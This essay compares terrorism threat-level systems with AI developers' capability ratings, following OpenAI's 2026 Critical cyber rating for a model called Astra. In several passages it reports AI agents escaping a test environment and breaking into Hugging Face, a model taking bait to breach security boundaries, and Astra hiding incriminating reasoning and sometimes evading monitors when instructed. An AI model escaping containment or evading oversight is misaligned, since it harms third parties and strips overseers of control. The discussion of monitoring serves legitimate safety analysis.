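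The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, but this time DHS issued no bulletin. *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (HSToday, 2026), an opinion article by a former intelligence official, pointed out the next day that DHS had not updated the NTAS website since 17 February because its funding had lapsed. A week later the White House held back a separate warning for state and local police, according to *White House halts security bulletin warning of Iran-related threats* (Jao, Hesson and Bose, 2026). *'A lack of consistency'* (Talcott, 2026) described a continuing disagreement inside the administration over how to handle such warnings. At the end of April the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained that DHS had issued no NTAS bulletin for nearly a year, despite at least four violent extremist attacks since the war began.

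The federal government still issued some warnings. Talcott reported bulletins about lone attackers and cyberattacks, and ABC News' *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (2026) described a September bulletin about foreign terrorist groups encouraging attacks. But people who relied on the NTAS website in March could not tell whether the government saw no new threat, had no money to update the page or could not agree on what to write. With a standing level, people can at least see when officials think the danger has passed.

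### Duties that bind the company itself

An AI developer controls the model it rates, so the duties attached to an AI tier can be much more precise than "take extra precautions at public events".

To meet the ASL-3 deployment standard in its May 2025 policy, Anthropic had to work out how people might misuse the model to cause a catastrophe and build several layers of defence, so that one could catch what another missed. Its testers then had to try to break through these defences and show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get consistent help that went well beyond what other tools offered. After release, Anthropic had to keep monitoring and quickly close any new ways around the defences. It could give vetted users a less restricted version if other controls, such as identity checks and logging, gave equal assurance.

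It had to protect the model's weights against most thieves, including criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but not against the most capable states. It expected roughly 5% to 10% of its employees to work on this.

When Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, it turned these standards into specific controls. Separate AI programs checked users' questions and the model's answers as they appeared, and blocked dangerous material about weapons. Employees needed a second person's approval to access the weights. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its servers, so that a thief would take a long time to copy a file as large as the weights and the company would be more likely to notice.

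Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, the safeguards for a model rated High must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI lists three kinds of evidence that malicious users cannot do such harm: the model reliably refuses to help them, monitoring catches them early, or only people the company trusts have access. A separate list covers the risk that the model itself pursues the wrong goals, and includes human oversight and limits on what the model can access. A High rating also requires security measures, such as tight control over access to the weights and outside audits.

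"Sufficiently" and "highly unlikely" leave room for judgement, so two companies could read them very differently. Bush's directive also left federal agencies room to choose their measures. But the AI companies are supposed to test whether their safeguards work before relying on them, which is more than DHS usually asked of the states.

### What everyone else should do with a rating

A published AI rating also reaches people outside the company's control, and for them it has most of the weaknesses of a colour-coded alert. Suppose a developer announces that its new model is High for biological weapons. A hospital learns something about what the model can do, but not whether anyone intends to use it in an attack, with which agent, or where. In Shapiro and Cohen's formula, N is every hospital in the world. The developer has probably also announced that its safeguards are adequate, which implies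 that the hospital needn't do anything.

The rating could become useful if it came with more detail. If tests showed that the model helped mainly with one group of pathogens, a public health agency could check whether hospitals can diagnose and treat the diseases they cause. But publishing the detail might help an attacker, so the developer would have to share it privately, much as governments do with intelligence.

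The maintainer of widely used software can do more with a High rating for cybersecurity, which at OpenAI can mean that a model automates finding and exploiting serious flaws. The maintainer could check the code again, release fixes faster and prepare for more reports of flaws. All of this was good advice before the rating, just as keeping an emergency kit was at green. A private report of a particular flaw, with a suggested fix and the date the AI developer will make the flaw public, is far more useful. It has everything NTAS alerts were supposed to have: a specific threat, advice and a deadline.

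A government has more options, since it can test the model itself, warn hospitals and software companies, and in some places restrict a release. The rating does not specify which agency should do any of this, or how soon. Shapiro and Cohen's remedy may suit AI better than terrorism, because a developer usually knows months ahead that a more capable model is coming. Developers, agencies and the industries at risk could agree beforehand what each would do if the model reached High. For example, the developer might have to give the health ministry its test results a month before release, and the ministry might have to tell hospitals whether they needed new tests or drugs. DHS never adopted the remedy for terrorism, so there is no record of how well it works.

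## How often levels change

Officials last changed the national colour of the American terrorism scale on 9 January 2004, lowering it from orange to yellow. It stayed yellow for more than seven years, until the Department of Homeland Security abolished the colours in April 2011. Terrorism levels elsewhere have also gone years without changing, and none of the four countries below has used every step of its scale nationwide.

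| Scale | Nationwide changes | Longest spell at one level | Never used nationwide | Latest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, HSAS (2002–2011) | 10 | Yellow, 7 years 3 months | Green, blue, red | Abolished |
| United Kingdom (public since 2006) | 18 | Substantial, 4 years 2 months | Low, moderate | Severe (October 2026) |
| Australia (present scale, since 2015) | 2 | Probable, 7 years | Not expected, expected, certain | Probable (June 2026) |
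| Netherlands (since 2005) | 6 | Substantial, 6 years 9 months | Minimal, critical | Substantial (2025) |

The American count leaves out alerts for single industries. Kirby (2013), in *A Critical Geography of the Homeland Security Advisory System (2002-2011)*, counted eight moves to orange and one to red. Three of the orange alerts covered only financial firms, public transport or aviation. The red alert applied only to flights from Britain and lasted three days in August 2006.

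Britain's level appears to change most often, but eight of its 18 changes were moves into or out of four short spells at "critical". According to Sky News' *How the UK's terror threat levels work* (2026), it has most often been "severe". Up to mid-October 2026, it had been "severe" on only about 52% of days and "substantial" on nearly all the rest.

The level on Australia's previous scale had changed even less often, staying at "medium" from 2003 until September 2014. The Dutch government has used its top level once, after a gunman opened fire on a tram in March 2019. That level applied only in the province of Utrecht and lasted a few hours.

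### How much the colour told people

Information theory offers a way to measure how much a scale tells people who check it. The unit is the bit, the amount a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the answer is nearly always "no", hearing "no" again teaches much less. For a scale that spends a share *p* of its days at each level, the average information per reading is

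H = sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the levels in use.

HSAS had five nationwide orange periods, lasting 14, 20, 30, 10 and 19 days, or 93 days in all. The scale began on 12 March 2002 and, according to the American news site GantNews, was replaced 3,332 days later, on 26 April 2011. Other accounts differ by a few days, which hardly affects the result.

| Colour | Days | Share of days | Contribution in bits |
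|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Yellow | 3,239 | 97.2% | 0.04 |
| Orange | 93 | 2.8% | 0.14 |
| Red | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 3,332 | 100% | 0.18 |

A five-level scale carries the most information, log₂(5) or 2.32 bits, when it spends equal time at every level. HSAS was at yellow on 97% of days, so people could nearly always guess the level without checking, and the scale carried about 8% of the maximum.

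The figure of 0.18 bits a day overstates how much people learned from the scale, because it assumes they had forgotten the previous day's colour. For someone who remembered it, the average was about 0.025 bits a day. All the nationwide changes happened in the first 22 months. On the same assumption as the 0.18 figure, the average was 0.58 bits a day over those months and zero afterwards.

This measure shows how much a scale varies, but not whether the changes were right. A warning system with a low figure can still be useful. A smoke alarm is silent nearly all the time, but its rare signal matters a great deal. An orange day was similarly informative, at about 5.2 bits. An official who picked the colour by rolling a die would have scored nearly the maximum while telling the public nothing about terrorism.

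Three of the five national HSAS levels were surplus. With only two colours in use, the system could carry at most one bit of information. By the same calculation, the British level carried about 1.02 bits, almost the same as a fair coin toss. The British system also has five levels, but in practice it has mostly used two and rarely a third.

### Why levels stick

An official who lowers a level shortly before an attack will have to explain the decision for years, as JTAC did after July 2005. Leaving the level too high causes the official much less trouble, because police forces and companies pay for most of the extra guards and nobody can point to the day the level should have come down.

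This is hard to prove from the record because officials rarely admit to protecting themselves, but there are hints. When ASIO lowered the Australian level in November 2022, its head, Mike Burgess, said he could "almost guarantee" that it would rise again. When ASIO raised it in August 2024, Burgess (2024) recalled that remark in *National Terrorism Threat Level* and added that ASIO stood by the earlier decision. He saw a need to defend the decision even though it had seemed reasonable. The Department of Home Affairs' *National terrorism threat level* (2022) reported ASIO's finding that fewer extremists intended to attack in Australia than in 2014. However, British analysts have lowered their level nine times since 2006, five of them from "severe" to "substantial", so fear of blame does not always prevent a reduction.

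Threat levels seem to need a triggering event before they change. Seven of Britain's nine increases came within days of an attack or the discovery of a plot. The latest followed a stabbing in Golders Green, north London, on 29 April 2026, which seriously injured two Jewish men. The next day JTAC raised the level to "severe", which the Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025 (accessible)* (2026) defines as an attack being highly likely in the next six months. But the government's announcement, *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026), attributed the increase partly to a threat that had been rising for some time. If so, the level had been lagging behind the threat, and the attack gave the analysts a reason to correct it. When a scale has few levels, the threat can always change somewhat before the level does, and the public cannot tell how much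 it has changed.

American officials readily lowered alerts that they had tied to a date. They lowered the first after the anniversary of the September 11 attacks, and later ones after the Hajj, Memorial Day and the winter holidays. The aviation alert of August 2006 was not tied to a date, and it was still at orange when the scale ended 1,720 days later, although British police had arrested the plotters at the outset.

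Few rules force governments to reconsider a threat level. Britain's levels have no expiry date, according to the government's web page *Terrorism and national emergencies*, so "severe" stays in place after six months without an attack unless officials change it. Bush's directive called for reviews at regular intervals, but every review could leave the level unchanged. NTAS went further by giving each notice an expiry date. The Dutch counterterrorism coordinator has published an assessment two to four times a year since 2005, but the level has changed only six times. The threat may have been that steady, but scheduled reviews don't guarantee that the level will change.

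### Australia's wide middle step

The way the government defined Australia's level also makes it slow to change. "Probable" requires a better than even chance within a year, and the definition in the Australian Government's *Current National Terrorism Threat Level* covers attack planning as well as attacks. That threshold is low for a country of Australia's size. *The changing Australian threat landscape* (Gunaratna, 2026) reprints a June 2026 speech in which Burgess said that ASIO and the police had foiled 31 major plots since 2014, or roughly 2.6 a year. If plots arrived at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a given year would be about 93%. The chance would fall below half only if plots became rarer than one every 17 months.

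The calculation is rough because real plots come in clusters, but it suggests that the level can fall below "probable" only in unusually quiet times.

Raising the level is no easier. The Australian Government's *National Terrorism Threat Advisory System* reserves the next level, "expected", for concerns about a specific threat. Burgess said that ASIO had no intelligence of a specific attack, but that political violence was becoming more likely than "probable" suggested. He compared this trend to climate change, which makes storms more likely even though no one knows when the next one will come. So a rise in the general danger from 55% to 95% would not change the level, because the next level requires a different kind of evidence.

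The Strategist's *Many, varied audiences for ASIO's Annual Threat Assessment* reported that ASIO was discussing reform of the levels with the Department of Home Affairs. *Australia's security environment degrading, spy chief warns* (Jose, 2026) quoted ASIO chief Burgess's complaint that the level misses "concurrent, cascading and compounding threats", which include spying and sabotage as well as terrorism. Britain began a similar review in May 2026. In *National security developments and the national threat level*, security minister Jarvis told Parliament that the present system covers only terrorism, although hostile states were also encouraging violence. If a level covered more dangers, officials would have more reasons to raise it and more to rule out before lowering it.

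### "Shields Up"

CISA started its "Shields Up" campaign in February 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, although it had no specific, credible threat to report. It warned that Russia might use cyberattacks to retaliate for Western support of Ukraine, and it urged every organisation, however small, to prepare. Its advice included requiring a second proof of identity at login, testing backups and reporting even minor suspicious activity.

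CISA never named a condition for ending the "Shields Up" alert, and the campaign continued as the war went on. In June 2022 CISA's director, Jen Easterly, and the national cyber director, Chris Inglis, wrote that this heightened vigilance was the new normal. In November 2023 CISA added a second campaign, "Shields Ready", for long-term preparation, and described "Shields Up" as a campaign for urgent action on specific threats. It does not seem to have announced an end to the 2022 emergency.

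Russian hackers disabled satellite modems across Europe on the day of the invasion, but the feared wave of destructive attacks on American infrastructure did not come. The warning may have been a false alarm, it may have worked, or Russia may have had other priorities.

An open-ended alert does less harm when its measures are easy to maintain. Once a company has set up a second login check, it may as well leave it on. But keeping staff on call overnight, or sending every odd event to a senior manager, takes continuing effort. If an alert mixes both kinds of measure and has no end date, each company has to guess which ones it can drop. American officials had handled this better in November 2004, when they lowered the alert for financial firms on the ground that permanent protection was now in place.

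### Do false alarms dull the response?

It seems obvious that people will stop listening to warnings that come to nothing. The evidence is more mixed.

The evidence on the effects of false alarms under HSAS is mostly anecdotal. Kirby writes that many state and local authorities began to ignore increases as costs mounted and no attacks followed. Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Terrorism Threats to Improve Public Safety* cites Fox News polls in which 78% of people did not know the current level or were unsure of it, and 90% had carried on as usual after a recent increase. In the polls that Shapiro and Cohen cite, far more people knew the colour, but about as few had changed their routine. None of these polls compared people who had lived through many false alarms with people who had not, and people may have carried on as usual because officials told them to.

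The police, at least, responded to the early alerts. The economists Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok studied daily crime in Washington, DC, from March 2002 to July 2003 and found that it was about 7% lower on days when the alert level was orange, which they attributed to extra officers on the streets. Their estimate is an average over four alerts, so it can't show whether the response faded from one alert to the next.

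Tornado warnings provide much better data, because the National Weather Service issues thousands of them and about three in four are false. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared the casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the share of recent warnings in each area that had been false. After controlling for other influences, such as the tornado's strength, they found that a false-alarm share one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. If this relationship is causal, false alarms matter about as much as how early a warning comes.

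Simmons and Sutter measured casualties, though, not whether people took shelter. Surveys of how people respond to false alarms have produced conflicting results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) questioned 804 people and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, but that people's beliefs about how often warnings were false had no relation to the real rate in their county. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019), with four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, also found no relation between beliefs and the real rate. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to shelter. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015), by contrast, found that beliefs did follow local accuracy, and that people who saw more errors trusted the Weather Service less.

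If residents don't know their county's false alarm rate, it is hard to see how they could be reacting to that rate. Counties with many false alarms may simply differ from others in some unmeasured way.

Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) avoided this problem with an experiment in which student volunteers decided, night after night, whether to salt an imaginary town's roads. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how often its advice was a false alarm. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, and a modest cut in false alarms made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped more. This suggests that a warning agency gains little by slightly reducing its false-alarm rate and more by telling people how likely the danger is, though the students had much less at stake than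 people facing a real storm.

Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found a similar pattern with hurricanes. They interviewed coastal residents after two storms in 1996 had prompted evacuation orders within a couple of months of each other, and found that earlier false alarms played little part in decisions to stay or leave.

The effect looks much clearer where alarms are constant. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, during which patients' monitors sounded 5,070 alarms. No action was needed for 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward. The more unnecessary alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one.

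So the fear that a few false terrorism alerts will ruin the public's response is probably exaggerated. However, none of these studies tested a level that stays high for years, and boredom with a fixed colour may work differently from distrust after a false alarm. The nurses are a closer parallel for AI companies, because staff who review activity flagged by automatic monitors may see many harmless alerts every day, whatever tier the model is in.

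### AI ratings have mostly gone up

Anthropic and OpenAI have raised their ratings four times since May 2025 in the cases below.

| Date | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, as a precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | First High for biology, for ChatGPT agent, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | First High for cybersecurity |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | First Critical for cybersecurity, for Astra |

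Each of OpenAI's last two steps took about seven months, and the evidence was firmer for the second. In July 2025 OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, whereas it later had demonstrations of what Astra could do. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra did far better than its predecessor and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work with experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

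Once the steady rise has brought every leading model to High for biology, readers learn nothing from the rating, just as they learned nothing from the yellow threat level after January 2004. The safeguards the rating requires still matter, but readers will need the test results to compare two models.

Better safeguards are a weak reason to lower a model's rating, because the rating describes what the model can do and so determines which safeguards it needs. Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful requests in OpenAI's tests of ways around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI was right to rate it Critical anyway. If good safeguards lowered the rating, the company would no longer have to keep them, and the danger would return when it removed them. American officials could lower the alert for banks in 2004 on the basis of new protection only because that protection was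 meant to stay in place.

Stronger defences in society are a better reason to lower a rating, at least for cybersecurity. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical is whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The result depends on the systems as well as the model, so if defenders use Astra to find the flaws first and repair them, the same model might no longer meet the test a year later. OpenAI planned to give vetted defenders access for this kind of work, and it was reporting the two new V8 flaws to the software's maintainers. It would still have to wait to lower the rating until the repairs reached the hospitals and water companies that update slowly, which could take years.

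In biology, OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 means that better vaccines or tighter control of laboratory supplies would not lower the rating.

New evidence matters most for the precautionary ratings. A good laboratory study might show that novices with the model did no better than novices without it. The study would have to use the model with its refusals removed and with skilled help in getting the most out of it, or it would show only that the safeguards worked. It would also need enough participants to rule out a small improvement, which could still matter if thousands of people had access. Such studies tend to finish after a newer model is out, so the company would also have to decide whether the result applies to the newer model.

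## What happens when the top level is reached

Britain has spent about 13 days at "critical", the top of its terrorism scale, since the government began publishing the level in August 2006. Each time, police were looking for particular people, and the level came down after they made arrests. OpenAI's Critical rating for cybersecurity can't end in a similar way, because a model keeps its abilities after training. The company released its first Critical model two days after confirming the rating.

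### Four spells at "critical"

| Dates | Why JTAC raised the level | What had happened by the time it came down |
|---|---|---|
| 10–13 August 2006 | Police had broken up a plot to blow up airliners over the Atlantic with liquid explosives, and some plotters might still have been free | Police had arrested about two dozen people |
| 30 June–4 July 2007 | Two car bombs failed to explode in London, and the next day attackers drove a burning vehicle into Glasgow Airport | Police in Britain and Australia had arrested eight people |
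| 23–27 May 2017 | A suicide bomber had attacked a concert in Manchester, and police did not know whether he had worked alone | Police were holding eleven suspects |
| 15–17 September 2017 | A bomb had partly exploded on a London Underground train, and the bomber was at large | Police had arrested two men |

No attack took place during any of these periods. The arrests may have prevented one, or nobody else may have been planning one. After the Manchester bombing, a court eventually convicted only the bomber's brother of helping him. But four days of extra caution did little harm compared with a second bombing. The soldiers who had taken over guard duties from armed police returned to barracks within about a week.

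Some of the measures remained long after the threat level was lowered. In August 2006 airports banned liquids from hand luggage, and in November they eased the ban to a limit of 100 millilitres per container. Most British airports still applied that limit in 2024. The limit addressed a weakness in airport scanners that the arrests had not fixed.

### Red and DEFCON 1

The airliner plot also caused the only red alert in HSAS's history. On 10 August 2006 the homeland security secretary, Michael Chertoff, raised the level to red for flights from Britain to the United States and to orange for all other commercial flights. Three days later he lowered the level for the flights from Britain to orange. The red alert brought extra screening and a ban on liquids, but flights continued.

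Bush's directive had suggested much more drastic measures at red, such as closing public buildings and restricting transport. Because Chertoff applied red only to a single group of flights, nobody found out what effect a nationwide red alert would have had, or how officials would have decided it was safe to reopen the country.

No public record shows that American forces have ever declared DEFCON 1. The military does not announce its current level, so a brief or local declaration could have stayed secret, but a worldwide one would have been very hard to hide. Among the nuclear forces, Strategic Air Command came closest when it went to DEFCON 2 in October 1962. Even at DEFCON 1, using nuclear weapons takes a separate order from the president. Staffs rehearse DEFCON 1 in exercises, but the plans for it have never had a real test.

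The designers of all three scales intended the top level for temporary emergencies. WHO's phase 6 also ended after 14 months, when the 2009 influenza pandemic was over.

### What Critical required on paper

OpenAI has used the word "Critical" for two different rules. Its first framework (OpenAI, 2023) had four levels, from low to critical, and OpenAI scored each model without and with safeguards. It would release a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop a model further only if that score was high or lower.

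This rule was a little looser than the ban on developing critical models that people sometimes remember. Development could continue if safeguards brought the score down to high, and work to make the model safer could continue in any case. OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that such a model would not start critical-level tasks unless somebody told it to.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the second score, which came from repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model, because it had come to think this was a flawed way to judge the safeguards. It also dropped the two lower levels. Since then, a model rated Critical has kept that rating however strong its safeguards are, and OpenAI has assessed whether those safeguards are good enough.

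| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First way to reach Critical in cybersecurity | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects, without human help | The same, but in many hardened, real-world critical systems |
| Second way | Planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal | The same |
| Condition for further development | Safeguards bring the risk down to high or below | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk; development halts until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard for them |
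| Condition for release | Safeguards bring the risk down to medium or below | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |

OpenAI made its Critical threshold easier to reach by replacing "all software projects" with "many" hardened systems, meaning systems with extra defences against attack. Even so, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, says the threshold "sounds extremely high".

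So OpenAI had made the rating easier to reach and now required less of models that received it. In 2023, a model that could attack some hardened targets by itself might have been rated only high, but even a high model needed safeguards that brought it down to medium before release.

The 2025 rule on halting is harder to interpret. OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. It gave detailed examples of safeguards for High but none for Critical, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. The halt would therefore end when OpenAI finished writing a standard, which needed no outside approval.

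### From "cannot rule out" to release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills escaped from their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra, then unreleased, was not involved. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks while it tightened security.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. In February,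 Anthropic had withdrawn its own promise to pause. According to a White House official, OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily.

OpenAI never suggested that it might abandon its Astra model. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company would eventually release it.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the new monitoring. Automatic detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If those find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so a suspicious run should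 not continue merely because nobody has made a decision. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by about 20%.

Many Astra projects were still on hold at that point, as was OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Smaller runs continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place, and confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical.

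### The evidence for the rating

The most persuasive evidence came from Astra's attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra broke through the browser's defences after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to try that version, which took another 12 hours. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

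Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on the "hard" challenges rose from 17% to 39%. But neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top group, "elite", and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

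OpenAI seems to have been cautious, at least in judging what Astra could do. It could have used those results to argue for a lower rating, because its threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and its own supervised tests had covered one browser and one operating system. A company determined to avoid the rating could have asked for more examples and released the model as High in the meantime.

### The safeguards and the release

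On 1 September OpenAI said its safeguards had to cover both people misusing Astra for serious attacks and Astra taking harmful, unauthorised actions. To test for the second danger, it drew on the Hugging Face incident, giving models extremely hard tasks and leaving the surrounding security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, took the bait in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. A week later OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting.

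Four outside companies looked for ways around the misuse safeguards and found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found some new ones and worked to block them.

Monitoring was a less dependable safeguard for Astra, the first Critical model, than for a High one. OpenAI reported that Astra could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra did so unprompted, but the ability matters because the monitors are supposed to catch a model that decides to misbehave.

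After the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. The company put GPT-6 Astra on general release on 3 September but withheld the advanced cyber abilities. According to Fortune (2026), those with early access included the US government and some companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, though OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, a vetted service for defenders.

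In one set of OpenAI's tests, standard Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a software flaw was exploitable, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. Defenders need such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first, so the restriction hinders them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the restriction would prevent some legitimate security work. The safeguards could also interrupt tasks unrelated to security.

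Chertoff had done something similar in 2006, when he applied red to flights from one country and left the rest of American aviation at orange. He and OpenAI both reached the top level but limited its strictest measures to a small area. Chertoff could be fairly sure which flights were in danger, whereas OpenAI has to recognise a dangerous request when the same request may come from a thief or a bank's security team.

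### What the British tests added

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own results on 1 December. By then OpenAI had also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the models' attack on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network AISI had built. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's security design had been reviewed and its builders had planted no attack route, so the models had to find their own.

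GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, failed every time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier AISI network only in April, and the AI Security Institute reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

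Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Its main caveats were that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error had given the model a head start. Real defenders might or might not have noticed an intruder within five hours.

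AISI wrote that the results showed a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. The results are most relevant to the second way of reaching Critical, attacking hardened targets when given a broad goal, for which OpenAI's September announcement had offered less evidence. They do not help much in judging whether OpenAI should have released Astra, because a test with the safeguards off cannot show how well they work, and because the results came out three months after the release.

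Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. British companies learned more from that advice than they could have from the rating, which had been public since September and had not changed.

### A trigger or a stopping point

There is a good case that the Critical rating worked. Within a day of finding that it could not rule out the rating, OpenAI announced the finding, paused work and tightened security. It held back a major training run for weeks, took on substantial monitoring costs, and kept the most dangerous abilities from ordinary users. It did all this under a voluntary policy, while competitors were free to carry on.

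It is hard to tell how much of what OpenAI did was due to the rating. The two-week training pause and some of the new security were responses to the break-in at Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that Astra was weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that the company then took extra time over safety. The rating's clearest effects were the pause in non-compliant Astra work, the monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent and the limits on cyber access. OpenAI might have adopted some of these without a rating, because its agents had just broken into another company.

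The opposite reading is that Critical no longer marks a stopping point. In 2023 OpenAI used the word for a risk at which development would stop unless safeguards reduced it. In 2026, 27 days passed between the first announcement and general release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases but that "neither is stopping". It added that the leading companies had settled on the word "pacing".

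The halting rule of 2025 is the best test of this, and OpenAI's conduct does not fit it well. Some Astra training continued in August because it met the new security requirements. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had not yet confirmed the rating, and that by the time it did, it had specified much stricter safeguards. But the same framework called for extreme caution with models forecast to reach Critical, and OpenAI had not made the update it had promised to make first. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. It announced a revision only on 18 August, when Astra was already suspected of reaching Critical. An outsider cannot identify a document called the Critical standard, or the day the condition for ending the halt was met.

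On this evidence, Critical worked reasonably well as a trigger for safeguards but hardly at all as a stop. Stopping would not necessarily have been better, because defenders can use Astra to repair flaws that another company's model might find next year, and holding Astra back would have delayed those repairs. But that is a reason to write a different rule, openly and in advance, rather than keep the word "halt" in one that is so easy to satisfy.

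One release also does not show what OpenAI would do if it could not make the safeguards good enough, because OpenAI found Astra's sufficient within a month. A harder test of the rule would be a model that stayed unsafe for a year while rivals sold theirs.

### A top level that may be permanent

A top level with no clear end can stay in force long after the event that triggered it, as it did in France. The country's Vigipirate plan reserves its highest level, "attack emergency", for the limited period of a crisis. The government moved to it in March 2024, after gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow, and was still there more than a year later. During that time, it could not have raised the level further if an attack had seemed imminent in Paris.

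An AI developer reaches the same position much faster. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are both rated Critical, and every leading model that follows presumably will be too. AISI's test cannot distinguish between them either, since both passed it every time. OpenAI's framework has no cybersecurity tier above Critical to mark a further increase in danger, although the EU's code of practice asks developers to define at least one tier that their models have not reached.

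Irregular's unsolved challenges suggest that a higher tier could begin when a model succeeds against fully hardened targets, which Astra did not do. The wording about flaws in all software that OpenAI used in 2023 and later abandoned would describe an even higher tier.

Adding steps helps only for a while, so the top tier also needs rules that make sense if it never ends. A pause and a safeguard should have separate conditions. The pause is temporary, like "critical" in Britain. The developer should write down beforehand what will end it, such as named tests that the safeguards must pass and a person outside the product team who confirms the result. The safeguards should continue as long as the model has the ability, like the airport limit on liquids, and they need regular testing because attackers keep learning. If OpenAI had published such conditions in 2025, anyone could have compared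 them with what it did in August 2026.

The framework has the same rule about halting in biology, so OpenAI has another chance to publish its standard for ending a halt before a model reaches the Critical threshold. Astra scored below the provisional warning marks for Critical there, and OpenAI has begun to prepare for a model that reaches them. It has held a workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, is developing four detailed scenarios, and has expanded its list of possible safeguards. If it publishes the standard in time, outsiders will be able to check whether a halt ended for the reasons OpenAI gave in advance.

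## Why AI developers rewrote their tiers

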